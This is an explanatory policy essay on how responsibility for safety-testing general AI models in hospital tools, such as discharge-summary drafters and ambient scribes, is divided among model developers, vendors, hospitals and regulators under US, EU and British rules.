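# Who should bear responsibility for safety testing when general AI models enter hospitals

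## General models in hospitals and the parties who could test them

A general model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Engineers often call these "foundation models", and the term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model". Hospitals mostly use these models inside other software, such as an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, or a function that summarises a long patient record. Such tools are generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used some form of generative AI in 2025.

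The US Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisory committee, says that companies typically do not create a general model for one product and generally do not intend it as a medical device. Somebody still has to establish that a tool built on the model is safe to use on patients. That could be the company that trained the model, the vendor that built the product, the hospital, an outside testing body or a regulator.

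### Why a general model is harder to test than a risk score

Predictive AI, which hospitals have used for much longer, outputs a risk score or a category. For example, a sepsis score uses a fixed list of measurements to estimate the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital tests the score by running it on data from past patients whose outcomes are known and counting the correct and incorrect predictions.

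Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inpatients will develop sepsis. A tool's sensitivity is the share of those 50 that it flags, so at 80% sensitivity it flags 40. Its specificity is the share of the other 950 that it doesn't flag, so at 90% specificity it raises 95 false alerts. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, which here is 40 of 135, or about 30%. At a hospital where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 7% (8 of 107 alerts). This is the basic case for local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients and workflow before relying on it.

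Calibration is how closely a tool's stated risks match what happens. If the tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk of an illness, about 20 of them should develop it. Drift is a change in the tool's performance over time because patients, clinical practice or the model have changed. In a silent trial, also called shadow deployment, the hospital runs the tool on live data but hides its outputs from staff, so testers can check them against actual events before anyone relies on the tool.

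Much of this does not work for a tool that writes text. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's digest, summarizes the difficulties the FDA listed in a discussion paper of August 2026. Inputs are open-ended, so no test set covers all the cases the tool will be used for. Similar prompts (the instructions sent to the model along with the patient's data) can yield different outputs, so a tester has to run each case several times. The tool can also change after the test, whenever someone updates the underlying model, the filters around it or the prompt.

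General models can also be used for many tasks, and a good result on summarising notes is little evidence that the same model can answer patients' messages well. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), points out that with some broad-purpose tools the user defines a new task each time. It makes the hospital's own deployment team responsible for setting the range of uses and testing across all of it. That is a lot of work for a team that may consist of a ward lead and someone from IT.

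Summaries also have no single right answer, and two good ones may hardly share a sentence, so testers use clinicians' ratings or count inventions and omissions against the record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) used the second method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 10% of the summaries contained inaccuracies, but 42% contained invented content and 47% left out something clinically relevant, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden most of the problems. Most of the errors were minor, with a mean score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm.

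### From the model developer to the bedside

A discharge summary is a letter telling a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, which drugs the patient now takes and what should happen next. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, with an ordinary supply chain, that drafts the central part of this letter at a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen with about 1,300 beds.

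OpenAI, the model developer, trained GPT-4o, which it has since replaced. Microsoft hosted the model on its cloud service. Epic, the market-leading US vendor of electronic health records (EHRs, a hospital's main patient-record software), built the drafting tool, chose the model, wrote the prompt and decided which parts of the record to send. The hospital, as the deployer, puts the product into use. In routine use, a clinician must review and edit the draft before it becomes part of the letter.

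Each party in this chain knows different things. The hospital's researchers could not swap the model or adjust its settings, and the exact wording of the prompt is Epic's trade secret. The researchers had the patients' records but did not share them with Epic or OpenAI in identifiable form. OpenAI knows how it trained GPT-4o but has no particular reason to know how staff on a ward in Groningen write their notes.

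In other arrangements, one party fills two roles. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported in September 2026 on the connection of OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's records, which makes the model developer a vendor as well. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where staff installed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the hospital's own machines and built an assistant around it. That hospital took over the vendor's work, including the testing. But Richwine and colleagues found that, of the US hospitals that use AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, 67% get the tool solely from their EHR developer.

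Regulators oversee only parts of the chain. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA looks to the manufacturer of a finished device to evaluate that device, and does not treat an evaluation of the general model as a substitute. Many documentation tools are not legally devices, so they fall outside the FDA's authority. Mehri and colleagues likewise hold that the Groningen tool is not a medical device under European rules. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA stresses that its August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance.

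### Four levels of testing

"Testing the AI" can mean four different activities, and arguments about who should do it often go wrong because people mean different ones.

| Level | What the tester examines | A test for the discharge tool | Who holds what the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The general model alone | Summarise a standard set of anonymised records and count the inventions | Model developer, or an outside body with access |
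| Product | The model with its prompt, chosen inputs and screen | Compare drafts with full records from several hospitals | Vendor |
| Local site | The product with this hospital's patients, staff and language | Silent trial on one month's discharges | Hospital |
| After deployment | The product in use, repeatedly | Rerun fixed cases after an update; audit a sample of signed letters | Hospital and vendor |

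The FDA's discussion paper describes a similar approach in different terms. It combines benchmarking (fixed, reusable tests away from patients), "clinical confirmation" under realistic conditions, for which a silent trial is one option, and monitoring after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the first two amount to what device makers already know as verification and validation. She also notes that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should specify what a tool with varying outputs is supposed to do, and without that specification nobody can set a pass mark.

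The Groningen evaluation falls somewhere between product-level and local testing. Eight clinicians, two per case, blindly compared 292 AI summaries with physicians' summaries for the same patients. The total scores did not differ, but the AI summaries were shorter and less complete. Both raters trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. Twenty AI summaries had serious gaps, most often in the account of the patient's course or the plan for further care.

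The raters reported no invented content, but they did not have the full record, so a plausible but false statement could have passed. Even if all 292 letters were free of invented content, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, so that rate would mean up to about ten such letters a week. The researchers also generated each summary only once, with the randomness setting at zero, and did not measure how much the output varies. They had switched off editing to judge the raw text. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, later piloted a tool of this kind with physicians at a Dutch academic hospital.

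Any test at these levels also needs a human comparison, because the letters that doctors write are often poor. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study at five London sites in which practising physicians checked 1,294 summaries against the full records. They gave 26.2% of the drafts from GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of clinicians' own summaries. The physicians were reviewing old cases, though, so the study did not test whether clinicians would catch mistakes at the end of a shift.

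### Five ways the discharge summary could fail

An AI draft might list a blood thinner the patient never received. The model developer can know how often its model invents content in general, but the vendor is the first who could measure how often the finished tool does so, by comparing drafts with patient records before release. Each individual error then reaches the clinician who signs the letter, and clinicians are fairly good at catching errors of this kind. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department in which doctors reviewed 58 AI drafts and removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions.

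A dropped allergy is harder for the clinician to notice because it is not on the page. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice tools, gives the same reason why omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Here the vendor could have known about the gap before any testing, because it decides what data the model receives. In Groningen the model received the problem list, coded events and certain types of note. It received laboratory results and vital signs only if a clinician had written them into a note. If a hospital keeps allergies in a separate field and the vendor leaves that field out, a better model will not restore them. A hospital can also find the gap by checking a batch of drafts against its allergy list.

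Hospitals should be responsible for finding errors in how a model expands local abbreviations. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, depending on the ward. Neither OpenAI nor Epic can collect every department's shorthand, so local validation is the first real chance to see these errors. Relying on the signing doctor to catch them works badly. In the paediatric trial, doctors corrected only 6 of 22 wrong expansions, presumably because the sentences still read normally. None of the discrepancies in the final records was rated as seriously consequential, but the trial analysed only 117 cases from one department.

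The company that silently updates a model is the first to know about the change. Whether the vendor knows depends on its contract and on whether it reruns its own tests. The hospital may notice nothing until the letters start to look different. The FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so the question is unsettled even for vendors. A hospital could check for changes by keeping a hundred old cases and rerunning them every month, if the vendor's software allows it.

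Finally, clinicians may over-rely on the model's output and stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can grow over months of good drafts, and a short test before deployment will probably miss it. The hospital is best placed to see it, or the vendor if its software logs what users do with each draft. How often doctors edit is a poor measure, because in the paediatric trial they edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still let most of the wrong abbreviations through. Somebody has to compare the raw draft, the signed letter and the record. Waiting for complaints is not enough either, since the volume of feedback fell when the assistant that Yuksel describes went from a pilot with 28 physicians to more than a thousand users.

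### Duty, ability and liability

Responsibility for testing can mean a duty to test, the ability to test, or liability for harm. A duty to test is a legal or contractual obligation to carry out a particular test. The ability to test depends on access, data, staff and money. Liability for harm determines who pays when a patient is injured, whether or not anyone tested.

The duty to test, the ability to test and the blame for a failure can fall to different parties. Under long-standing FDA guidance, a device maker that builds on off-the-shelf software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the safe performance of the device. The FDA drew the parallel with general models in its 2024 briefing. With these models, the vendor has the duty, but the model developer has part of the ability. A hospital has the records and patients that a local test needs, but many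 health systems lack the expertise to foresee what could go wrong, as Joyce and colleagues report. The doctor who signs the letter may be blamed for an abbreviation that most doctors in the paediatric trial would also have missed.

So three questions need separate answers at each of the four levels: who must run the test, who can run it, and who is liable if it was never run or was run badly. A legislature could order every hospital to validate its discharge tool, then find that most have nobody to do it. A court could hold a hospital liable for an allergy the tool left out, even if only the vendor could have foreseen the omission.

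## What United States rules require of each party

The United States has no single law on AI in health care. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, regulators mostly rely on existing law about medical devices, privacy and consumer protection. Safety testing requirements depend largely on whether a tool is legally a medical device. Device makers must usually give the FDA evidence of a product's safety and performance before selling it. If a tool is not a device, almost nothing in federal law requires anyone to measure how often it is wrong.

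### The four criteria for exempt software

AI counts as a device, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention mainly from labelling and marketing. In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. One exclusion covers clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the four criteria for this exclusion. The maker must intend software that meets all of them:

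1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
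4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software may use a radiologist's written report, but it is a device if it analyses the scan itself. Software fails Criterion 3 if it advises patients or their families, or replaces the clinician's judgement.

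Whether software meets criterion 4 depends on how quickly the clinician must act and what the vendor discloses. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once cannot review the basis for a recommendation, so it treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. For less urgent tools, the agency recommends that the vendor explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, on what data, and with what results. The output should also show the clinician when expected information is missing from the record.

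These recommendations are the closest thing to a testing requirement for exempt software, but they are not binding. A vendor that concludes its product is exempt does not have to show the FDA its reasoning or its results.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. It replaced a 2022 version that had annoyed much of the industry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the earlier version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

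The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a vendor could stay outside device law if its software listed several suitable antibiotics, but not if it recommended one of them. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

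Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says such software can now count as "non-device", but the FDA promises only enforcement discretion, meaning that it chooses not to apply the law. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* finds the new reading confusing, because the guidance still treats a specific diagnostic or treatment output as a reason to fail criterion 3. The guidance gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate, so in practice the vendor will make the first judgment. The FDA could also withdraw its discretion without new legislation, which would leave hospitals running uncleared devices.

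The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It still intends to regulate the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Cooley cautions that the relaxed position covers only some risk scores.

The FDA kept its concern about automation bias and now discusses it under criterion 4. Cooley objects that the agency's only support is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That criticism of the citation is fair, but newer evidence supports the concern. Doctors in the paediatric trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations while reviewing drafts, and criterion 4 relies on that kind of review as a safeguard.

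On 7 January, the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The 29 January version of the revised CDS guidance still refers readers to the withdrawn document. Vendors therefore now have less federal advice on how to test such software.

### An ambient scribe, a chart summary and a chatbot

An ambient scribe that only turns a conversation into a draft note is probably not a device. The Cures Act has separate exclusions for this sort of office work. *Step 2* of FDA's online questionnaire for software makers covers administrative support such as billing and appointments, and a later step covers software that stores, transfers, converts or displays records equivalent to a paper chart. Congress wrote both exclusions before any product could compose a clinical note from speech, so they fit scribes imperfectly,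 but a scribe's recording of a conversation is not a measurement of the patient's body.

A new feature could change a scribe's legal status. In its guidance, the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device. If a scribe adds a diagnosis or a drug that the doctor never mentioned, the vendor has to apply the four clinical decision support (CDS) criteria to that feature. A note-writing tool that a hospital has approved may become a decision-support tool within months, and nobody has to tell the hospital that the legal position has changed.

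The second tool summarises a patient's chart and suggests a diagnosis, for example "probable heart failure". The guidance describes very similar software, which proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and narrows them to one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA does not intend to regulate such software if a clinician reviews and finalises the result. If the tool also interprets the ECG trace, or watches hourly oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, it is a device.

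A tool built on a general model will have most trouble with criterion 4. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The agency still calls it a device, partly because clinicians cannot learn whether the development and validation data were independent of each other or how the cases were distributed, and partly because they cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation. A vendor that builds on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot describe the model's training data in that much detail because it does not have the information. It could publish its own validation results and link every statement in the summary to its source note. It is hard to predict whether the FDA would accept that, since none of the worked examples in the guidance involves a general model.

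For the third tool, a chatbot, the answer depends on who sells it and for what purpose. If a doctor asks a consumer chatbot about a drug interaction, there is generally no device for the FDA to regulate, because the developer has not offered the chatbot as a medical product. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, is harder to treat as a general product. The criteria would apply to whatever clinical functions OpenAI intends it to have. Answering a doctor's question about guidelines would fit the exclusion well if the answer included references and the doctor had time to read them. Interpreting an uploaded scan or advising on a patient who is deteriorating would not fit it well.

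The criteria treat each software function as having a fixed purpose, but the user of a chatbot chooses a new purpose with every question. Covington explains that the FDA's August discussion paper would instead grade generative tools by how strongly they direct an action and how serious an error would be. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reports that the FDA has also asked for comments, due by 13 August 2026, on how exempt software affects patient safety.

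### Clearing a device, and changing it later

Most AI devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale for the same use, and submits evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective. If no suitable predicate exists, the manufacturer can apply by the "De Novo" route, in which the FDA classifies the new type of device and sets conditions for it.

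For imaging AI, the evidence typically comes from testing the tool on stored scans with known diagnoses, sometimes along with a study of how radiologists perform with and without it. The FDA does not require the manufacturer to repeat this testing in every hospital that buys the tool, so a cleared tool can still perform poorly on a particular hospital's patients.

The manufacturer must also run a quality system, which includes documented verification and validation of the design, and investigate complaints. It must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. But a hospital will only report a software problem if someone there suspects the software. If a cleared tool left an allergy out of a summary and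 the patient had a reaction, the incident report would probably describe a prescribing error.

A significant change to a cleared device ordinarily needs a new 510(k). Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan instead. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. The FDA authorises the plan in advance. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it reached 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on fresh data from several hospitals. It would then not need a new application for each update. The FDA has published final guidance on these plans for AI, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists guidance covering all medical devices among the agency's priorities for 2026.

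General models are difficult because another company, the model developer, changes them. A vendor could write a plan for moving from one version of a model to the next, with a fixed set of test cases and a pass mark. The plan would only work if the vendor could stay on the old version until testing was finished, and keep it if the new one failed. That depends on the vendor's contract with the developer. The FDA can enforce the plan against the vendor, but it has no comparable authority over a developer that does not make a device.

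Almost all the general models now in US hospitals got there without FDA review. The FDA seems to have authorised very few generative devices, if any. MedTech Dive knew of no regulated use in September, but Topflight Apps, a software company, writes on its blog that the FDA has cleared a product built on a language model, made by a company called UpDoc. The two accounts may be compatible, because a language model can hold the conversation in a product while fixed rules produce the medical output. However, a vendor's blog is weak evidence for a clearance.

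### The refusal of Harrison.ai's petition

In 2026 the FDA declined to reduce testing before sale. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, had petitioned on 22 October 2025 for a partial exemption from 510(k) requirements for software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities on scans and software that sorts urgent cases. Under the exemption, a manufacturer that already held a clearance for a device of the same class would not have needed another clearance for its next product.

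According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA's letter of 1 April 2026 raised concerns about variation in the devices' performance, the risks of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the FDA's view that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such a device. The agency suggested using change control plans to achieve some of the petition's aims.

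RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, had objected to the petition partly because of general models. It pointed out that these models can take on many tasks with very little training for each, while vendors have uneven access to real patient data for validating them. It also warned that the exemption would let in entirely new products, including some with novel designs, as well as small improvements to old ones. Harrison.ai maintains in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the refusal, that it never wanted fewer safeguards and that slow access to new tools harms American patients.

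Aguilar (2026) noted in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, that the agency rejected the proposal despite the Trump administration's mandate to remove barriers for health AI companies. The FDA held that monitoring imaging AI after sale cannot replace testing it beforehand. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the treatment of exempt software, since federal law guarantees neither monitoring nor testing for a chart summary that meets the four criteria for exemption.

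### Record vendors and the end of the disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, has until now filled part of that gap. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the ONC's HTI-1 rule, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software must manage the tool's risks and show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog, reports that these include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

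HTI-1 took effect for these tools in January 2025. On 26 October 2026, the ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty from 28 December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that vendors will no longer have to keep reviewing and updating their risk practices to stay certified. The government estimates that the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, will save $1.55 billion.

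The ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams. I don't expect a busy doctor to read 31 entries about a sepsis score, but a committee deciding whether to buy it needs most of them.

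The argument for relying on the FDA is also weak, because Congress has put many of these tools outside the agency's authority. HTI-1 never set a minimum accuracy, and it did not cover products that a hospital bought elsewhere and connected to its records, but it did require the record vendor to document what testing it had done. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information about an exempt tool will have to negotiate for it, and Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts.

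### What hospitals must do

The main federal duty on hospitals as users of AI comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper scoring charts. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

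What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it. The end of HTI-1 therefore makes this duty harder to carry out, since the source attributes included the use of such inputs. General models also make it harder. A sepsis score has a readable list of input variables, but a general model processes whole notes, in which any sentence may mention a patient's race or disability. A hospital could test whether such details affect the output by changing one of them in a set of notes and comparing the results, but the regulation does not prescribe any test. The regulation also covers only discrimination, so a summary tool that left out allergies equally often for all patients would comply.

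State laws add duties to inform patients and to keep a person involved. Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. These requirements do not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice. The prohibition applies to developers as well as hospitals.

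In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Another Texas law, House Bill 149, requires that patients be told when AI is part of their treatment. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy on its own.

None of these laws requires a hospital to test a tool before using it. California's exemption and the Texas review duty both rely on a clinician to catch errors, but neither sets a standard for how well the clinician must catch them. Accreditation bodies and malpractice law may require more of hospitals than these statutes do.

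### What model developers must do

Developers of the largest general models have legal safety duties, but these concern disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds of incident include help with making a biological weapon and a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

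New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law has the same revenue threshold, a similar duty to publish a safety framework and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

A model that invented a diagnosis in one in a hundred discharge letters would trigger neither law, even if thousands of hospitals used it. SB 53 may help hospitals a little by requiring developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release it. This could at least show whether a developer discourages clinical use.

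The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments concern how a company governs itself, so a company could pass an audit of them without anyone having checked any clinical summaries.

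Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged. The final text of HTI-5, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), already refers to "super intelligence (SI)-enabled" products. Searching recent federal documents only for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss some relevant ones.

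### Duties and gaps by party

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Party | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report critical incidents (California now, New York from January 2027) | No duty to measure clinical accuracy or to warn hospitals before updating a model |
| Vendor of a device | Submit evidence before sale, run a quality system, report deaths and serious injuries, and obtain clearance or an authorised plan for significant changes | No duty to test at each hospital; may not control changes to the general model |
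| Vendor of exempt software | For predictive tools supplied with certified records, disclose 31 attributes and manage risks, until 28 December 2026 | Decides for itself that it is exempt; after that date, no federal duty to disclose test results or monitor accuracy |
| Hospital | Make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination; report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices; inform patients where state law requires it | No general duty to validate a tool locally or to monitor its accuracy |
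| Clinician | Review AI-created records in Texas | No standard for how many errors the review must catch |
| Outside testing body | None | No federal law requires a vendor or hospital to commission an independent clinical test |
| FDA | Review devices before sale and oversee them afterwards | No device authority over exempt software or over general models that nobody offers for medical use |

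## What European Union and British rules require of each party

The European Union regulates hospital AI through two laws that can apply to the same product. The Medical Device Regulation has governed software with a medical purpose since May 2021. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers all kinds of AI, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It relies on device regulations from 2002 and on safety standards that the National Health Service (NHS) sets for its suppliers and hospitals.

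### Intended purpose and the notified body

As in the United States, whether software is a device depends on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The Medical Device Regulation's list of medical purposes includes monitoring and predicting disease, and regulators judge the manufacturer's intention from its clinical evaluation, label and sales material. Software that tells a doctor which patients probably have heart failure is a device, but software that only stores or transmits records is not. EU law has no counterpart to the American exclusion for clinical decision support, so a vendor cannot avoid device regulation by showing the doctor the basis for a recommendation.

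The device's risk class determines who checks the manufacturer's evidence. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to an operation, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess devices before sale. Manufacturers certify ordinary class I software themselves, but little software that advises clinicians is in that class.

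The manufacturer tests the software. A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical file, including the clinical evidence, but doesn't normally run the software on patients' records itself. After sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence and must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

### How the AI Act adds to device law

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body, known as a notified body for medical devices, to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official FAQ on how the two laws interact, explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are therefore high-risk. The AI Act does not change their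 device class. Manufacturers can meet the requirements of both laws with one quality system and one technical file, and the same notified body can assess compliance with both laws.

Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, and a system on that list does not need assessment by a notified body to count as high-risk. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services.

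A tool that is not a medical device usually falls outside both routes. If the Groningen researchers are right that their discharge-summary tool is not a device, neither law requires Epic or the hospital to measure how often the tool leaves something out.

### Duties of the model developer

The AI Act calls the model developer the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each new model, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.

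The minimum contents of that second package include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the origin of the training data, but not evaluation results. A vendor may get those results by asking, but only the authorities have a clear right to them under the Act. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A hospital that installs such a model on its own machines may therefore get less information than a vendor that pays for access.

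The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model with standard methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health, but only those that can spread at scale. The EU's code of practice for these developers concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. As in California, the duties do not cover clinical accuracy.

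### Duties of the high-risk provider and the hospital

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must identify the risks, use test data that suit the place and setting where hospitals will use the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that fit its intended purpose. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and monitor its performance after sale.

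If a discharge tool counted as a high-risk device, its vendor might decide that no more than 1 in 200 drafts may omit a recorded allergy. The vendor would then have to test the tool against that limit before selling it. The Act lets the vendor choose the limit, although a notified body can challenge it. American law requires less of exempt software.

The hospital, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. It must monitor the system and, if it controls the automatic logs, keep them for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident to the vendor immediately, and then to the authorities.

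None of these duties requires the hospital to validate the tool locally before first use. The closest is the duty to ensure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls them. A hospital that records allergies in a field the tool never reads would have trouble meeting it. The hospital must also monitor the tool based on the vendor's instructions, so if those are vague, it has little to monitor against.

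Before first use, public hospitals must also assess how most Annex III systems, such as emergency triage tools, could affect fundamental rights. The assessment must cover which groups of patients the system could harm and how staff will supervise it. Hospitals can complete it on paper, without testing the system on any cases.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use is also a provider. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who gives a device a new purpose or alters it in a way that may affect its compliance.

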